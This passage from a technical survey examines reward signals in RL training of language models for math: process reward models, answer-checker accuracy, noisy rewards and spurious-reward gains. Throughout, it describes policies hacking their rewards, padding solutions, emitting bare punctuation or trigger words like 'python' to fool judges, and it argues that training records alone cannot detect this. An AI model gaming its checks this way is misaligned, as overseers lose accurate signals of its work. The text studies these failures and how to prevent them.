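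Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this in PURE's main experiments, but it does not always work. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tried the same 10% mixture with two other PRMs. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with one of them, exploitation began earlier with the answer checks than without them. PURE's combined reward also failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores. At step 361, long and repetitive solutions with right answers began to appear, and training collapsed within five updates. The answer checker accepted these solutions, and the PRM's training data contained nothing like them.

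Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative PRMs, which write out their judgments, would do better. *ScalePRM* used such models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Without format constraints on its solutions, the policy reached the maximum PRM reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps by exploiting the PRM rather than by improving at mathematics.

### PRIME: updating the reward model during training

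PURE changes how training uses the scores of a fixed PRM. PRIME, introduced by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, instead updates the PRM as the policy changes. Updating an ordinary PRM this way would require new step labels for every batch, but PRIME needs only a right-or-wrong label for each final answer, which the answer checker already provides.

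PRIME gets a reward for every token by comparing the probabilities from two language models:

r(yₜ) = β · log [ π_φ(yₜ | y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<t₎) ]

Here yₜ is the current token, and y₍<t₎ is the problem and everything written before that token. π_ref is a reference model, and π_φ, the implicit PRM, is a second language model that is updated during training. The reward is positive if the implicit PRM assigns the token a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. The constant β is 0.05.

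Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the token rewards in a solution add up to β times the log-ratio for the whole solution. PRIME passes this total through the logistic function and treats the result as the predicted probability that the answer is right. It applies the same cross-entropy loss as Math-Shepherd, but with one label per solution instead of one per step.

Minimizing this loss raises the totals of successful solutions and lowers those of failed ones. The labels don't mark which steps are good, but some text appears much more often in failed solutions than in successful ones, and lowering that text's probability is an efficient way to reduce the loss.

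In the counting problem, the reference model opens correctly 60% of the time and wrongly 40%. If training moves the implicit PRM's probabilities to 90% and 10%, the correct opening gets a reward of 0.05 × ln(0.9/0.6) = +0.020 and the wrong one gets 0.05 × ln(0.1/0.4) = −0.069. As with Math-Shepherd's labels, a flawed step that often leads to the right answer can still score well.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had already used such log-ratios to choose among finished solutions. Adding step-level data to the training gave no further improvement there. PRIME's contribution is to use the log-ratio as a reward and update it continually. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each training step then proceeds as follows:

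1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and an answer checker marks them right or wrong.
2. PRIME discards problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The implicit PRM and the reference model assign a reward to every token.
4. The answer labels update the implicit PRM.
5. Each token's advantage combines the answer reward with the token rewards from that point on, both measured against the other solutions to the same problem. PPO's clipped objective then updates the policy.

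The updates strongly affect the implicit PRM's accuracy, which Cui and colleagues measured as how often it scored a right solution above a wrong one. A fixed version's accuracy started high and fell as the policy changed, while the accuracy of updated versions rose. They also trained the implicit PRM on 500,000 extra examples before the run. This version did worse than a plain copy of the policy's starting model, possibly because the examples came from other models and didn't resemble the policy's own solutions.

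The formula may also limit padding, although the paper doesn't test this. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token that the reference model predicts with 99% confidence can earn at most 0.05 × ln(1/0.99), or 0.0005. Stock phrases are made of such predictable tokens and earn almost nothing, which could help explain why PRIME can sum its rewards without the early collapse seen in PURE's experiments.

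PRIME's two headline numbers compare it with the same algorithm using only answer rewards, with both runs starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. PRIME reached the same success rate on the training problems in 40% as many steps, a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Both numbers measure performance during training, not on benchmarks. On seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, PRIME averaged 41.0% after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for training with only answer rewards and 28.8% for the starting model. On the five mathematics benchmarks alone, PRIME's lead over answer rewards was 3.3 percentage points, and the two methods tied on AIME at 20.0%.

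PRIME's saving in computing is smaller than its 2.5-fold saving in steps, because it has to run two extra models over every solution and train one of them. GRPO had removed the need to train a second network, and PRIME brings it back. Some saving probably remains, because sampling rollouts usually takes much of the time in this kind of training and PRIME adds no rollouts.

### Step scores only when the answer reward is silent

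PURE and PRIME add step rewards to answer rewards throughout training. VeriGate, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, uses PRM scores only when every solution in a group is wrong, because the answer rewards are then identical and GRPO can't learn from them. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO. When it uses PRM scores, it sums them from each step onward, subtracts the group's average of these sums and divides by their standard deviation.

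Most of the protection comes from this gate. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 31.16% on GSM8K with the product of PRM scores as its reward. It scored 71.00% when that reward applied only to groups with no right answer, and 72.10% with the full VeriGate method.

The paper also proves that VeriGate's advantages don't change if all the sums for a problem increase by the same amount or grow by the same factor. But padding adds more to early steps than to late ones, so the proof doesn't apply to it. If a group consists of the three-step and five-step solutions from the PURE example, the wrong step has an advantage of −1.53 in the short solution and +0.15 in the padded one. VeriGate therefore brings back the incentive to pad, although the gate limits it to problems on which every attempt failed.

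Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for the 7-billion one. These are averages of relative gains, so going from two to three correct answers out of 30 on AIME counts as a 50% gain. In percentage points, the average improvements are 3.0 and 1.6. The smaller policy's gain over Dr. GRPO, the simple correction from the previous section, is only 1.2 points.

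Another option is to phase out the step reward. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, with a language-model judge scoring each action. When the step reward kept a fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising while the model made redundant tool calls and finished fewer tasks. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, out of 50, kept the early benefit and avoided most of the harm. On the longest task, which took more than 60 turns, this approach scored 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcome rewards alone. On the three shorter tasks, outcome rewards alone did about as well.

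| Method | How the outcome limits the step scores | Policy size | Average with outcome reward alone | Average with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE, combined | Answer checks on 10% of problems | 7 billion (Qwen2.5-Math) | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| PRIME | Answer labels keep updating the PRM | 7 billion | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| VeriGate | PRM used only if every answer is wrong | 1.5 billion | 24.8% | 27.8% |
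| VeriGate | As above | 7 billion | 42.0% | 43.6% |
| Decaying weight (video editing) | Step reward falls to zero | 9 billion | 0.413 | 0.447 |

The tests differ, so only the two averages within a row are comparable.

### The case for answer rewards alone

All four methods beat their own baselines, but a well-run baseline can close much of the gap. PURE and PRIME both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Cheng and colleagues tested PRIME's final model on their five benchmarks, it averaged 48.9%, compared with 48.3% for their own run with only answer rewards. PRIME used 230,000 worked solutions and 150,000 problems, while the answer-reward run used about 8,000 problems and no worked solutions. The runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the step rewards, but they show that it is no larger than the effect of other training choices.

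Answer rewards also carry some information about steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that when several rollouts in a group share an opening, the update to that opening depends on their average result. This is why the shared score in the first section's table was positive on average for the correct opening and negative for the wrong one, with no PRM involved. The effect extends only as far as the rollouts share the same text, so it provides little information about steps in the middle of a long solution.

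The compute used for a PRM could instead generate more rollouts. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, going from eight rollouts to 32 cuts the share of groups with no right answer from 66% to 19%. Larger groups recover much of the missing signal on such problems, and the policy has no learned score to exploit. They hardly help if the policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, since 97% of groups of 32 would still contain no right answer.

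Step rewards can help most on such problems, but PRMs are least reliable there. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, PRM scores matched the correctness of answers fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on the harder DAPO-MATH set, where many correct solutions got low scores. After one epoch of GRPO, their policies still produced no correct answer in the group for about 40% of MATH problems and 78% of DAPO-MATH problems. A gate like VeriGate's would therefore rely on the PRM most often on the harder problems, where its scores are least accurate.

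All the mathematics results in this section come from policies with at most 7 billion parameters. Evidence from other studies is also limited. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. The best-known judgment from a much larger run is DeepSeek's decision against PRMs, but DeepSeek published no measurements to support it. For now, answer rewards are the safer default when the policy sometimes succeeds. The small experiments here justify trying step rewards mainly when the policy almost never succeeds.

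## Mathematical answer checkers: what happens when the reward is wrong

Answer rewards are a safe default only if the program that checks the answers is accurate. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the accuracy of common checkers and then trained the same policy with several of them. Rule-based checkers rejected many correct answers. Language-model judges accepted some of these, but when a judge was fine-tuned to be more accurate, the policy learned to exploit it.

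### How a program compares two answers

An answer checker works in three steps. Extraction finds the model's final answer, usually by looking for the last box or for a phrase such as "the answer is". Normalization removes differences from the reference answer that don't matter, such as spaces and dollar signs, and puts fractions into a standard form. The equivalence test then compares the two answers. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the model's solution ends with 0.5 in a box. A test that compares characters rejects 0.5 because the strings differ. A numerical test converts both to decimals and accepts, and a symbolic test accepts because 1/2 − 0.5 simplifies to zero.

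A checker's accuracy depends heavily on how the developer sets up these steps. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that gave four configurations of widely used checkers the same set of reference answers, rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Loosening the comparison can make a checker accept wrong answers. One checker in the audit accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, which is consistent with a relative tolerance of 0.01%.

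Whether two answers match can also depend on the question. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the problem asks for an angle and the reference answer is π/4, but a rule-based checker rejects 45°, which is the same angle.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Huang and colleagues sampled solutions to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o's judgments as the reference for which answers were correct. Two people also judged 1,000 answers, and GPT-4o's judgments agreed with theirs almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The table gives the recall of three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column comes from a separate set of general science questions.

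| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (mostly compares strings) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify, from Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics sets, so nearly all the errors were rejections of correct answers. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, probably because the problems that only they can solve tend to have complicated answers. A checker's recall can therefore fall during training as the model improves, even if the checker's code stays the same.

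High precision doesn't guarantee that a checker rarely accepts wrong answers, because precision also depends on how many answers are right. If 80% of answers are correct, a checker with 95% recall and 99% precision accepts about 4% of the wrong ones. If the policy were right only 10% of the time, the same checker's precision would be about 73%.

### Training with rules and judges

To recover correct answers, Huang and colleagues added a language-model judge that checked only the answers Math-Verify had rejected. The simplest judge was an untrained reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On its own, its recall on DeepScaleR was only 77%, because small models overthink easy comparisons, but adding it to the rules raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8%. The team also fine-tuned this model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. A fourth run used General-Verifier, a judge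 of the same size that other researchers had trained.

The policy in every run was Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. The accuracy figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

| Judge for rejected answers | Recall on DeepScaleR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 96.8% | 57.3% |
| Same model, fine-tuned to judge | 97.3% | 55.6% |
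| General-Verifier | 98.7% | 57.0% |

The untrained judge added 2.3 percentage points for 25.7% more training time. The fine-tuned judge had higher recall but added almost nothing. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers fell. The policy had learned to submit a single punctuation mark or long, meaningless text, and the judge accepted both. The 55.6% is from before this collapse. On the science questions, the policy trained with this judge reached 35.9% at best, below the 36.4% it scored before training.

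Huang and colleagues then tested the judges by submitting thirteen kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted bare symbols 29.5% of the time and the untrained judge 23.6%, so both had much the same weakness, but the policy had not exploited it in the untrained judge. The team suspects that the policy was too weak to do so. If so, the 57.3% run is weak evidence that the untrained judge would withstand stronger policies.

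The xVerify family of judges rarely accepted these answers. xVerify gives a verdict without reasoning first, and its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the answers of any of the six main kinds. When the team trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. Huang and colleagues recommend judges of this type because, they argue, a misleading answer has more chances to influence the verdict when the judge writes out its reasoning. That is plausible, but xVerify was the only family of this type they tested, and its training data could also explain its robustness.

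### What random errors do to the signal

Suppose the checker accepts each wrong answer with probability a and rejects each correct one with probability b, regardless of what the answer looks like. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If the policy solves the problem with probability p, the average reward is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + Jp. Subtracting this baseline gives the average advantage of each kind of answer:

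Correct: (1 − b) − (a + Jp) = J(1 − p)

Wrong: a − (a + Jp) = −Jp

A perfect checker would give 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J, which leaves its direction unchanged as long as J is positive. When J is 0, the signal averages to zero, and when J is negative, training favors wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues analyze GRPO-style training this way and ask when errors only slow learning and when they reverse it.

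*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based checker that may reject 12/36 because the reference is 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report the error rates they measured on MATH-500 for a rule-based checker and a language-model judge. The last column shows the result of applying these error rates to the counting problem, where p is 0.5 and a perfect checker would give ±0.5.

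| Checker | a | b | J | Average advantage at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | ±0.448 |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | ±0.251 |

Because the judge halves the signal without reducing the noise, training with it requires about four times as many rollouts as training with a perfect checker for an equally reliable update.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes accepting wrong solutions more harmful on hard problems. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, this judge still accepts 36% of its solutions, and only 12% of the accepted ones are right. The wrong solutions it accepts increase the standard deviation, so in large groups the average signal falls to 23% of its proper size instead of 50%. With the rules, it falls only to 94%. This may partly explain why, in experiments by Rad and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, accepting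 wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones at the same J. The model scored 20.8 on a programming test when the rewards had no errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejected correct answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones.

Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, a result that J doesn't predict.

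More compute does not always close the gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with injected errors and varied the number of rollouts per problem. The loss of accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts. A KL penalty is one possible cause of such a gap. The best policy under the penalized objective in the first section multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). If the reference model is correct 50% of the time and β is 0.25, this policy has 98% accuracy with a perfect checker and 88% with the judge above, and longer training does not change these limits.

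### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The calculation assumes that a and b stay fixed. If an error depends on something the policy can write, training changes how often it happens. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always compute correctly. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models for 500 steps. Each model started at around 20% accuracy or slightly below.

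| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

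Systematic rejections did little harm because the policy learned to avoid them. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector.

Systematically accepting wrong answers was far worse. With the 10% tolerance, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. "Certainly" led to a similar plateau, as the policy put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning. With "python", the policy stopped doing the arithmetic and wrote imitation code followed by an invented output.

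Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what usually accompanies the trigger. They define its conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over outputs y containing t

A* is the advantage under a perfect checker. To test the idea, separate OLMo training runs rewarded different three-word phrases. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs at first and had a C of −0.13. Rewarding it led the policy to repeat its instructions endlessly, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same C, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs at first. The policy learned to solve the sums before the phrase could spread, and accuracy reached 89%. A correct solution then earned the same reward with or without the phrase.

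An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly misleading. Accepting errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, halves the tolerated range and the initial error rate. Yet it gave worse results than accepting both, probably because it pushes every estimate in the same direction. The researchers designed these simple errors and tested them on a single arithmetic task, but the main patterns recurred with other random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

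Real judges fail in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became a stock phrase for introducing reasoning, with no reasoning after it, because the judge accepted the phrase alone. In another study, five of ten runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The exploited PRMs in the previous section had a similar weakness, and a later section describes a rule-based logic checker that accepts lists of labels instead of a rule.

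### Repairs and their limits

The most common fix is to run a second checker on rejected answers. TinyV (2025) uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model as its second checker. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV's second check added 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step take 6% longer. They point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

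Whether the repair helps depends on that missing figure. Suppose the answers rejected by the rules in the MATH-500 comparison go to the judge, and the judge's error rates are the same on those answers. The share of correct answers rejected falls from 10.4% to 1.7%, but the system accepts 33.6% of wrong ones, and J drops from 0.896 to 0.647. With these rules, the second checker improves J only if it accepts fewer than about 9% of wrong answers (0.104 × 0.838).

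Another approach leaves the checker alone and corrects the reward. If a and b are known, the trainer can replace the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

r̂ averages 1 for a correct answer, where r averages 1 − b, and 0 for a wrong answer, where r averages a. With the judge's error rates, an acceptance counts as 1.32 and a rejection as −0.67. This correction only shifts and scales the rewards, so GRPO's normalization undoes it completely. It has to be applied after normalization, where it mostly makes the updates larger. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate.

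Cai and colleagues also have a version that needs only b, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of the rules' rejections to a small model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this version raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had deliberately made the checker reject certain formats, but it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates both error rates from a set of labeled answers, and it gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with learned reward models. Neither method has been tested on errors that a policy can exploit. A correction calibrated for a = 2% would be useless once the policy had pushed a to nearly 100%.

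In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers hardened a judge against exploitation by searching for short strings that it wrongly accepted and fine-tuning it to reject them. The average number of wrongly accepted answers during training fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses across two datasets disappeared. A new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The study covered only one pairing of policy and judge, and a stronger policy might find the remaining strings by itself.

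*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, November 2026) addresses checks that can expose a wrong answer but can't confirm a right one. Its method, NOPO, doesn't treat acceptance as evidence of correctness. It lowers the probability of rejected solutions and never directly raises that of accepted ones. The downward push weakens once a solution is less likely than it was under the reference model. NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of rollouts in the group that passed, so four passes out of sixteen give a weight of 0.25, and a group with no passes has no effect. Without this weight, training would push the policy away from its failures with no indication of what to produce instead.

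NOPO did best on programming and logic, where failing a test or breaking a stated constraint proves an answer wrong. In mathematics, the policy's own model judged its solutions to olympiad problems. When it rejected a solution, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it rejected only 9% to 13% of wrong solutions. With sixteen attempts per problem, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 75.3% of problems when trained with NOPO and 74.4% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 76.5% with NOPO and 77.0% with GRPO. NOPO helps much less when the model gets only one attempt. On one programming benchmark, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 25.0% to 26.9%, while GRPO reached 37.2%.

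NOPO relies on a checker's rejections. Ordinary mathematical checkers are nearly always right when they accept an answer, but many of their rejections are wrong, so a policy that learned only from rejections would often learn to avoid correct answers.

### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

A model's accuracy can fall while its reward rises. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution but also some wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of solutions and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all solutions are correct. If it later accepts 70% and 30% of those are wrong, only 49% of all solutions are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published in September, that with a fixed checker of this kind, the data from training cannot in general reveal such a drop.

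The proof compares a situation in which every answer the checker accepts is correct with one in which some of those same answers are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same distribution of rollouts, gradients and weights. A monitor that uses only this training record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both situations, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

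Even when we know that some accepted answers are wrong, no method that uses only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the correct answers. Suppose the checker accepts two groups of answers and only one group is correct. An update that suppresses the first group helps if the second is correct and does harm if the first is correct. Neither more data from the same checker nor a KL penalty solves this problem.

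Anyone who reads the outputs can see that a lone punctuation mark is not a solution. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the reader has information about correctness that the checker's rewards don't contain. An audit supplies this information by establishing whether a sample of accepted answers is really correct. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and confirmed that the policy was exploiting the fine-tuned judge. Smaller audits can also detect a problem. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time.

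Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the training. Their method uses the audited answers to compute an extra update that makes wrong answers the checker accepted less likely and correct answers more likely. The method works if this update outweighs the push towards errors from the checker's rewards. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell as the reward rose, and the extra update reversed the fall even though they audited only some of the answers. The method depends on the audits being right, so using a model as the auditor could introduce new errors.

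Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler fix, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Which errors to repair first

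Two checker errors that look equally serious in an audit can have very different effects, because training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with 64 single-digit multiplications and a model of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong number. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong number without changing the error rate.

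Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong number for each problem, training reduced this to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong number for all 64 problems, the figure after training averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs. Accepting 41 on one problem, for example, makes the model more likely to answer 41 on every problem, and rejecting it on one problem makes that answer less likely on every problem. A wrong answer therefore tends to disappear if it is accepted on only a few problems, but can become more common if it is accepted on many. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

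Li and colleagues then compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the shared error left the model 98.7% accurate after training, while removing the scattered ones left it 90.9% accurate. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 to 38 percentage points. The setting is tiny and the researchers planted the errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models. But the result fits the cases above, since a judge that accepts a stock phrase will accept it for every problem.

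Researchers may also be able to predict which checkers a policy will exploit. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task in which a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. They compared the exact reward from this program with deliberately worsened versions. Before training, they measured how often each version gave the worse of two explanations a higher score and whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

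The most harmful versions of the checker gave scores that were too high. One checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision, so citing extra reasons was not penalized. As the model padded its explanations, the reward from this checker reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.87. Random errors only weakened the training. A version that checked only the decision gave nearly every rollout full marks, and 137 of its 150 training steps produced no signal. In ten repeat runs, the sufficiency check always did some harm, but the amount varied too much to predict. The paper treats checkers in mathematics as exact, but the recall figures above contradict this.

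Developers can run a similar test on a mathematical checker before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generates deliberately awkward answers and compares a checker's verdicts with the intended ones. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 that counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the developer requires. A stricter checker accepted the same 40 correct answers and none of the others, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, while Math-Verify could read 90. The stricter checker could also reject correct answers in formats outside this small test, and missed formats were already the main weakness of the rules.

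## Qwen2.5-Math: gains from random and majority-vote rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from coin-toss rewards is unexpected because they ignore the answer. A coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones, so the signal strength J from the previous section is zero.

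### Five rewards and ten models

Every run used GRPO with sixteen rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and only the reward differed. The untrained model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
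| Random | Half of all rollouts, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards also worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. At 0.1%, a batch of 1,024 rollouts contains about one rewarded solution. Shao and colleagues suggest that incorrect labels help because many are close to the right answer, and because the model still has to produce a readable answer to match one. Some of the labels may also be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that built labels from a model's wrong answers and found that 16.4% of those labels were correct.

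The gains mostly did not carry over to other models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards, but the Llama and OLMo2 models usually stayed the same or got worse with random, incorrect and format rewards. OLMo2-7B improved only with correct rewards.

The gains also shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

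### Clipping and a habit of writing code

Without clipping, the average update under random rewards is zero. Clipping changes this because it blocks further increases, but not decreases, once a token's probability has risen by 20%. As in the DAPO example, rare tokens soon reach this limit and very common ones never do. Common tokens therefore tend to gain probability from rare ones, and training reinforces whatever the model already does most.

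Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code and has to predict the output itself. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

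Shao and colleagues tested the habit directly by making models begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 64.4%, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the format reward only to solutions without Python, its gain disappeared. On MATH-500, the gain from incorrect labels remained under the same restriction, so code can't be the only habit involved.

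The evidence that clipping explains the gains is weaker. When the team removed clipping, random rewards gave no gain on average, but some runs still reached high accuracy. The first version of the paper left the mechanism unresolved, while the abstract of Shao and colleagues' 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

### Memorized benchmark problems

MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5, and its problems and solutions are available online. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen them by showing it only the first 60% of each problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It completed none of the LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025.

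This is strong evidence of benchmark contamination, meaning that the training text included test problems. Random rewards could then help the model retrieve memorized answers. This explanation is compatible with clipping, since a memorized solution consists of high-probability tokens, and Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain the retrieval.

To test the idea, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step calculations, and these gains faded on ten-step ones. They conclude that this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation, but the calculations were also much harder for the model than MATH-500. The answers were long decimals, and the model matched them exactly so rarely that the "correct" reward had to give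 partial credit for close answers.

### The strength of the starting model

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, roughly the reverse of Shao and colleagues' result. They also calculated that the raw update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter, because the random parts of the updates largely cancel out over training while a small bias accumulates.

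Their own explanation is that random rewards destroy less training signal when the model is already strong. Suppose eight of sixteen rollouts are correct. With correct rewards, each one's reward is 0.5 above the group average, for a total of 4. With fourteen correct, the total is only 14 × 0.125 = 1.75, so there is less signal to destroy. But on average, random rewards destroy all of it in both cases. The calculation can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises. It also gives the same total, 1.75, for a weak model with only two correct rollouts.

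The experiments are more persuasive than the calculation. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before unclipped training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't show similar gains, although Shao and colleagues had seen it improve slowly. These results show that the effect isn't specific to Qwen, but they don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of it on MATH-500.

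### Predictions for fresh problems

The three explanations disagree about problems the model has never seen:

| Explanation | Prediction for fresh problems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping amplifies a habit | Gains where the habit helps, but none without clipping | Some OLMo-2 gains fit the first part; tests of the second used MATH-500 and conflict |
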